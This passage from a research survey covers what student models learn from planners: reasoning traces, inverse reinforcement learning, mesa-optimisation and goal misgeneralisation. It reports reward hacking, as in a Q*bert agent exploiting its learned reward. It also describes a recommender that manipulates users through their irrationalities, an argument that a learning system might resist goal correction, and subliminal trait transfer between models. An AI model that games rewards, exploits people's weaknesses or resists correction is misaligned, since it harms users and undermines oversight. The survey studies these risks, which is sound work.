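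The Qwen3-8B results in the bottom three rows appear to differ from the others, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe them as largely consistent. The model did worse with swapped traces than with no traces on four of the five types, and only marginally better on the fifth. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78.2 to 99.3 per cent, and every correct plan there followed a valid trace. The researchers suggest that the model's original training may have included mazes, so that it needed only to learn the answer format. This would explain why it did so well without traces, but not why correct traces helped.

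The researchers next trained the from-scratch students with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans and ignored the traces. The Wilson student's accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 79.9 to 89.6 per cent, while the share of its correct plans with valid traces barely changed, from 97.1 to 98.2 per cent. The random-wall student's accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. Correct plans with valid traces fell from about 46 to about 39 per cent of all its answers, so the whole improvement came from plans with invalid traces. The swapped students also improved, to 99.5 per cent on Wilson mazes and 98.5 per cent on random-wall mazes, without ever producing a valid trace.

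### Why would an irrelevant trace help?

One explanation is that a long trace gives the network more computation to work on the maze, whatever the printed words are, because a transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token and later tokens can use the internal values from all earlier ones. Another is that the student may benefit from a familiar kind of text between problem and answer, or from practising on maze coordinates during training. Valmeekam and colleagues lean towards this second explanation. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces rose, and they conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A third possibility is that students learn part of the algorithm and use it where they can.

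Replacing the trace with meaningless symbols separates extra computation from the other two. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, did this with networks of about a million parameters that had to find the most deeply nested bracket in a string. The traces repeatedly deleted brackets that could not belong to the answer. In one test on unfamiliar depths of nesting, students with traces were right 95.4 per cent of the time and students without them 93.6 per cent. When dots replaced the contents of the trace, accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent. Filler does help some large models. In an experiment that *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked steps from 18 to 34 per cent. The maze study had no version with filler, so it can't separate extra computation from format.

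An experimenter can test whether a student uses the relevant content of a trace by comparing correct, damaged, swapped and missing traces on the same task. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial school arithmetic problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Two of the researchers also worked on the maze study, so this is not an independent replication. Their students trained from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. The researchers damaged a trace by scrambling its opening sentences into one unreadable block and leaving the rest intact.

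| Trace in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

(Always answering zero would score about 15 per cent.)

Here swapped traces were slightly worse than none, even though they added as much text in the same format. So neither extra computation nor format can explain why correct traces helped so much on long problems. Partial learning of the calculation is a much better explanation. The students with scrambled openings never produced a valid trace, but with 30 per cent scrambled they still far outperformed the student without traces. The scrambled block kept the right names and numbers, and the later sentences still contained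 real calculations. An invalid trace can evidently contain calculations that the answer depends on.

The maze results for students trained from scratch remain the exception. One possible reason is that the comparison student was very weak. After training on solutions alone, it solved only 10 per cent of Wilson mazes. Lehnert and colleagues' solution-only students did well once they had enough mazes, and Qwen3-8B needed no traces for this type of maze. Perhaps a network of this kind struggles to learn mazes from solutions alone, and any maze-like text in training helps it get started. If so, a swapped student should do nearly as well when forced to print its plan without a trace.

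A more direct test is to edit the trace partway through and see whether the answer changes to match. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three large language models. In the two Qwen models, the hints cut the share of answers containing an item from over 99 per cent to under 15 per cent. Traces can therefore affect answers in large models. Valmeekam and colleagues report no such test on the maze students. For a correct-trace student, the test could insert a statement that the search had found a route through a wall, then check whether the plan goes through that wall.

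Even a student that uses its trace may do some of its work outside it. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that Countdown students trained on shortened traces performed as well as those trained on full ones, and interprets this as the network doing part of the search internally. That would resemble the look-ahead in the chess network Leela, which outputs no trace.

### The goal is part of the input

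All these students receive the planner's goal along with the problem. In the mazes, the prompt names the goal cell, and every line of an A* trace gives the cost so far and the estimated distance still to go. A* minimises the sum of the two. In Countdown, the target number appears at the start of every state the search explores. In procedure cloning, the maze image includes the goal's location.

Success in a new maze with a new goal cell therefore shows that the student can pursue a goal it is given, as a copy of the algorithm would, but not that it has a goal of its own. The maze experiments also never varied the kind of objective, since every training plan took the shortest route to the marked cell. A student could learn to produce such routes without representing shortness as a goal. A test that asked for the longest route, or penalized crossing some cells, would be closer to the change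 of scoring rule in the junction game.

Puduppully and colleagues made a smaller change of this kind. Their training problems always asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When they kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, the student usually adapted, answering 86.9 per cent correctly on problems that originally needed 20 operations. But 3.7 per cent of the correct answers included calculations that the new question did not need, compared with 0.4 per cent before the change. With more irrelevant facts in the problem, this share rose from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. Most of the unneeded calculations led towards the answer to the original question, so the student had also learned a habit of working towards the last quantity.

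The printed search can also point to the wrong goal. A student trained on swapped traces prints a search of some other maze, but its plan still reaches the goal in its prompt 83.3 per cent of the time on Wilson mazes, so inferring its destination from the trace would usually give the wrong answer.

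## What changes if the student has the planner's objective and not only its way of playing?

The students trained on search records need someone to give them a goal. A student that has learned the planner's objective can work out good moves in situations where the planner never made one, so it might play better than the planner. It might also do more damage if the objective it learned is slightly wrong, because it will look for good ways to pursue the wrong objective.

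### Learning from demonstrators who all play badly

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so poor demonstrations lead to poor play. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, added one piece of information, a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give every state a reward. A demonstration's predicted return J is the sum of the rewards of its states. For each pair in which demonstration j ranks above demonstration i, training makes this loss small:

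−log [exp(J_j) / (exp(J_i) + exp(J_j))]

If the network predicts 3 for the better demonstration and 2 for the worse one, the loss is about 0.31, and if it swaps those predictions, the loss is about 1.31. A reinforcement learning program then trains on the task with the learned reward instead of the real one.

The ranking rules out some reward functions that the moves alone do not. A reward of zero everywhere would give all the demonstrations the same return, and the negative of the true reward would reverse their order. In the junction game, a person who ranks a game that ended at the 10 above one that ended at the 3 tells the student which outcome is better. A student that looks three steps ahead can then go right where the planner wrongly went left. But one such pair isn't enough to identify the reward, because the better game was also longer, and a reward for every step would explain the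 ranking equally well.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they recorded 12 episodes played by a program at different stages of its training, all well before it became good. The reward network's input was the screen with the score and remaining lives hidden. The table compares the results with a form of behavioral cloning that also used only the screens as input. Each method's score is the average from the best of three training runs.

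| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 15 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 40 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −16 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 373 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 333 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, but a high score doesn't prove it found the objective. In five of the games, the learned reward tracked the true score well, even for play much better than the demonstrations. In Q*bert it tracked the score poorly, and the program earned most of its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games, much like the reward for every step in the junction example.

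The rankings in the table came from the true scores. When paid workers compared videos instead, their judgements agreed with the true ranking for 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. These demonstrators played badly because their training was unfinished. A planner that always searches to the same depth gives a ranker less varied play to compare, but someone who controls the planner could run it at several depths and rank the results.

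### Keeping the objective when the world changes

An objective should be most useful when the demonstrated moves stop working. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by changing the environment after training. In their method, a discriminator tries to tell the expert's steps from the student's, while the student learns to fool it. The discriminator gives this probability that a step from s to s′ came from the expert:

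D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The function h is a potential of the kind described earlier, and it absorbs the parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in training. The student keeps the remaining part, g, which depends only on the state and so can't reward particular moves. If f can be any function of state and action, training ends with f = log π(a | s), which rewards the student for imitating the expert. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant under certain conditions, which include an environment without randomness, a true reward that depends only on the state, and an expert that is optimal apart from noise.

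In one experiment, students learned from an expert that walked around the left side of a wall to reach a goal. The wall was then moved so that the only way round was on the right. The students that had learned a reward used it to practise again in the new maze. Only the student whose reward depended on the state alone reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could also depend on actions led students back along the old path, which was now blocked.

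The second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, that had to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs after training. The student using the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs and scored 130.3, while a student that practised with the true reward scored 315.5. A policy copied by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns to act like the expert without keeping a reward, scored −58.8. On a standard ant task without damage, GAIL had scored 1,358.7 and the state-only method 1,089.3, so having the objective helped only after the change.

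The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's policy did not get to practise with the damaged robot. The experiment therefore shows that a student can use a learned reward to practise, but not that it can adapt immediately. The experts were also close to optimal. If the expert had been the two-step planner, the learned reward would probably have represented the planner's limit as a preference.

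### Searching for corrections to a cloned policy

A student can also use a learned objective while it acts. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, built a robot controller that starts with a cloned policy and searches for improvements to it. Besides the policy, SAILOR learns a world model, which predicts where actions will lead, and a reward model, which scores the predicted states by how much they resemble the expert's. It chooses an action like this:

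1. The cloned policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. The planner samples 256 sets of changes to them and runs each changed plan in the world model.
3. The reward model scores the predicted states, and another network estimates the value of what comes after them.
4. The planner concentrates on the kinds of change that scored best and repeats the sampling and scoring, for six rounds in total.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then starts again.

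On 12 simulated tasks, such as putting a loaf and a can into the right bins, SAILOR succeeded more often than a policy cloned from the same demonstrations. The researchers then gave the cloned policy up to 200 demonstrations, 5 to 10 times as many as SAILOR had. Its success rate levelled off at about 100 demonstrations and stayed below SAILOR's.

SAILOR had the same human data as the cloned policy, but it also practised in the simulator for 100,000 to 500,000 steps. That practice alone doesn't explain why it did better. Another method that also learned a reward and practised, but had no world model to search in, did worse than SAILOR even with five times as much practice.

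SAILOR learns a narrow objective. Its reward model learns what the expert's states look like, but not what the task is for. SAILOR recovers from its own mistakes but has no way to detect the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator always knocked over the same cup, the reward model would probably treat a fallen cup as a sign of progress.

### When better search makes a wrong objective worse

Better search usually improves play, but it can make a student with a wrong objective more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned reward and a learned model of how the world responds. If the reward has a consistent bias, a more accurate model of the world makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

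An addition to the junction game shows how this can happen. Suppose some corridors contain only a red prize that is labelled 50 but actually takes away 20 points, and every red prize in the training record is five steps away. The two-step planner never sees these prizes, so its moves give no evidence of what they are worth. A student infers from the record that prizes are worth the numbers on them. If this student searches two steps, it takes the 3 on the left, as the planner does, but if it searches five, it finds the red prize, goes right and loses 20 points. The student's objective is equally wrong in both cases, but the two-step search doesn't reach the red prize, so the error doesn't affect its move.

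Random errors in the inferred reward are less serious. Suppose the true values of the options and the errors in the student's estimates are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then, on average, half of the best-looking option's apparent value is real. The best-looking of 10 options has a true value about 1.1 standard deviations above average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 2.3. As the student searches more options, it overestimates its choice by more but still chooses a better one. More search is harmful when the options with the largest errors are also bad, as the red prizes are.

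Jain and colleagues looked for this problem, known as reward hacking, by having SAILOR's planner evaluate up to eight times as many plans as it did in training. Its success rate didn't fall, probably in part because the planner searches only for changes to a cloned plan and the researchers keep retraining the reward model on the student's latest attempts. The result is therefore weak evidence about a student that searches much more widely or whose reward model stays fixed.

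### Which kinds of copy are optimisers?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimisation for cases in which training produces a model that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The concern is that this internal objective may differ from the one used in training.

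Behavioral cloning trains the student to predict the planner's moves, including its mistakes, so the student's training objective differs from the planner's objective even if the student has learned exactly what that objective is.

A student that has copied the planner's objective is a mesa-optimiser if it finds its moves by searching, but it may not need to search. The final T-REX policy, for example, learned by practising with an inferred reward, and it may have learned good responses to each situation instead. SAILOR does search for plans that score well on a learned objective, but its designers wrote the search procedure, so training didn't produce the optimiser by itself.

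A copy of the algorithm also searches, but it gets its objective from outside, as the maze students do from their prompts. Whoever controls that input can change the search's goal, which makes the student easier to correct and also easier to misuse. If the planner's objective were fixed in the student's weights, neither an honest operator nor a malicious one could redirect it just by changing its instructions.

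A student that has learned only the planner's errors is not a mesa-optimiser, because it doesn't search. It can't outperform the junction planner, and it won't discover a harmful plan that the planner never came close to trying. It can still fail badly when the cues it relies on stop working.

### Following a bad guide

A student can skilfully do the wrong thing even if it has no explicit objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term as a model behaving in a new setting as though it had a different goal, while still being able to do the intended task. This definition is about behaviour, so it doesn't require the model to represent any goal internally.

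One of their examples is an agent that learned to rely on a demonstrator. The agent moves around a simulated three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knows the order is often present for part of an episode. The agent's developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with an extra task of predicting where the partner was, but never rewarded it for following. It still learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

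Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a very bad order. The agent followed it, kept losing reward, and ended up far worse off than an agent acting at random. Its inputs included its recent rewards, so it had enough information to detect the problem. An agent pursuing the reward would have stopped following the partner after the first penalties and explored.

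When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This did much less harm, because an agent that does nothing or moves randomly usually scores 0 or 1. The bad guide did more harm because the agent was still good at getting past obstacles and keeping up with it.

Every partner the agent met in training knew the right order, so it had no reason to distrust a guide. Its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners. Shah and colleagues tried more varied training in a different case, the platform game CoinRun. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level, which usually had the same result in training. Training on more varied levels prevented the failure. This remedy depends on someone foreseeing which variations will matter.

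*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes such failures from goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself is wrong, and notes that the two can occur together. Both can affect a student that trains on an inferred reward, because the inferred reward may be wrong and the student may then learn something else that happened to earn that reward during training.

### Learning people's weaknesses before their wants

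Learning what a planner wants often involves learning how it goes wrong, and knowing how it goes wrong can be dangerous. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that an AI system should know as much as possible about people's preferences, R, and as little as possible about their irrationalities, which are part of p. To get its way, a system that knows only people's preferences has to offer them something they want, while one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit those instead.

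They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five numbers describe how a video relates to preferences, such as its genre, and five describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. The user has matching numbers for tastes and for susceptibility to tricks. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user on preferences, and Δ_p the distance on tricks, then

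probability of watching to the end = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

The user's benefit is 10 − 100 Δ_R², and a benefit of zero means that watching was no better or worse than doing something else. The recommender's only objective is for the user to watch to the end.

A recommender that knew everything about the user succeeded in getting videos watched about 77 per cent of the time and left the user with an average benefit of −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video the user would most enjoy succeeded only 46 per cent of the time but produced a benefit of about 3. Recommenders that started with only the user's preferences or only the user's irrationalities did equally well at getting videos watched. The one that started with the preferences did less harm at first than the one that started with the irrationalities, but the benefit approached −2.4 for both as they learned the rest.

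The simulation supports the argument less strongly than it first appears to. Its formula for the user's benefit counts preferences but not tricks, so a recommender that learns the preferences first is almost bound to do less harm. The order of learning also makes only a temporary difference. The lasting harm comes from the recommender's goal, because full knowledge of a user's weaknesses leads to a benefit of −2.4 only when the recommender is trying to maximise viewing. Gorman and Armstrong would reply that the early period matters most, since a powerful system that is still learning might resist having its goals corrected.

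The argument also fits some weaknesses better than others. In the simulation, a cliffhanger attracts a susceptible viewer whatever the video is about, but a search limit doesn't make any particular option attractive. Knowing that the junction planner looks two steps ahead helps little in baiting a trap unless one also knows that it is trying to collect points. Similarly, the player who saved a lost ending against the 1983 chess computer needed to know both how far it searched and what it was trying to protect.

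Gorman and Armstrong recommend learning values directly instead of first learning biases and using them to deduce values from behaviour. Rankings like those T-REX uses are one way to do this, because they require no model of the demonstrator's mistakes. But it may be hard to prevent a system from learning about the mistakes afterwards. A student that has learned that the junction planner's objective is to get points, and then observes it passing up a 10 three steps away, has enough information to infer that the planner's search may be limited.

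### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also learn things from its teacher that don't appear to be in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that language models can pass on traits through unrelated text, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For example, they instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers, then train a student on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. The student may then say that its favourite animal is the cat.

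The student in these experiments starts as the same model as the teacher, and the lists carry a trace of the instruction. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the trait passes through the few digits where the instructed teacher and the ordinary model predict differently. When they excluded those digits from training, the effect disappeared.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. The rank sets how complex the addition can be. One student, whose teacher favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, the share was 1 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared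 when they trained all the weights instead.

The effect also depends on the text at the start of the conversation. One student was trained with an opening line that introduced it as ChatGPT. In tests, 97.9 per cent of its answers mentioned wolves when it was given the same line, but 0.9 per cent did when the line introduced it as Qwen, the model's real name.

It is still unclear under what conditions traits transfer through subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, which is well supported for the open models they studied. However, Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results by training OpenAI's models through a service that doesn't disclose its training method. Nief and colleagues also mention that Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) transferred such traits more consistently with a trained steering vector, a direction added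 to a model's internal values.

A liking for wolves is a disposition and falls well short of a planner's objective. An agent with an objective ranks outcomes and changes its actions when a different route leads to the outcome it prefers. The wolf student only became more likely to give a certain kind of answer, and changing the name in the opening line was enough to remove this effect. Showing that an objective had transferred would require a task in which the student could reach the preferred outcome only through actions that neither its training data nor its habits suggest. The experiments do show that checking training data for visible signs of a trait is not enough to keep the trait out of a student.

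### Is imitation safer than pursuing an inferred goal?

The case for imitation is that it keeps a student close to behaviour that people have already seen. Predicting moves does not require a student to look for extreme outcomes, so a small error in what it has learned is less likely to grow into a large one. Christiano points out that even a perfect imitator can only mimic its demonstrator. If the demonstrator is safe and conditions stay the same, this also limits the harm the student can do.

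The opposing case is that conditions rarely stay the same. When covariate shift takes an imitator into unfamiliar situations, it has no objective against which to judge that it is doing badly. It also copies mistakes, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis consider a particular risk in unusual cases. A student trained by imitation may still have goals. Millidge considers it possible that the student builds a direct optimiser inside the network, and nobody would have specified or checked that optimiser's goal. Researchers can at least test a separate reward function before a planner uses it. Brown and colleagues, for example, compared T-REX's learned rewards with the true scores.

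Whether the student does better than a clone of the planner depends on how often the inferred objective is wrong and how much harm the mistakes do. In the junction game, a student that has points as its objective and searches five steps scores 7 more than the clone whenever an ordinary 10 is three steps away. When the corridor contains a red prize, the clone gains 3 points and the student loses 20, a difference of 23. If these are the only two cases, the student does better on average as long as fewer than about 23 per cent of corridors contain red prizes. If a red prize did permanent damage, the clone could be the safer choice even if red prizes were much rarer.

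A student could keep several hypotheses about the planner's objective instead of committing to one. Shah and colleagues discuss training a system to keep every hypothesis that fits its data and to defer to a person when the hypotheses conflict. In the junction game, the student could consider both that a red prize is worth the number on it and that red marks a penalty. The two hypotheses give the same value for every ordinary prize, so the student would defer only when it found a red one. In a richer environment, almost any action will be bad under some hypothesis, and a student that acts only when all its hypotheses agree may hardly be able to act.
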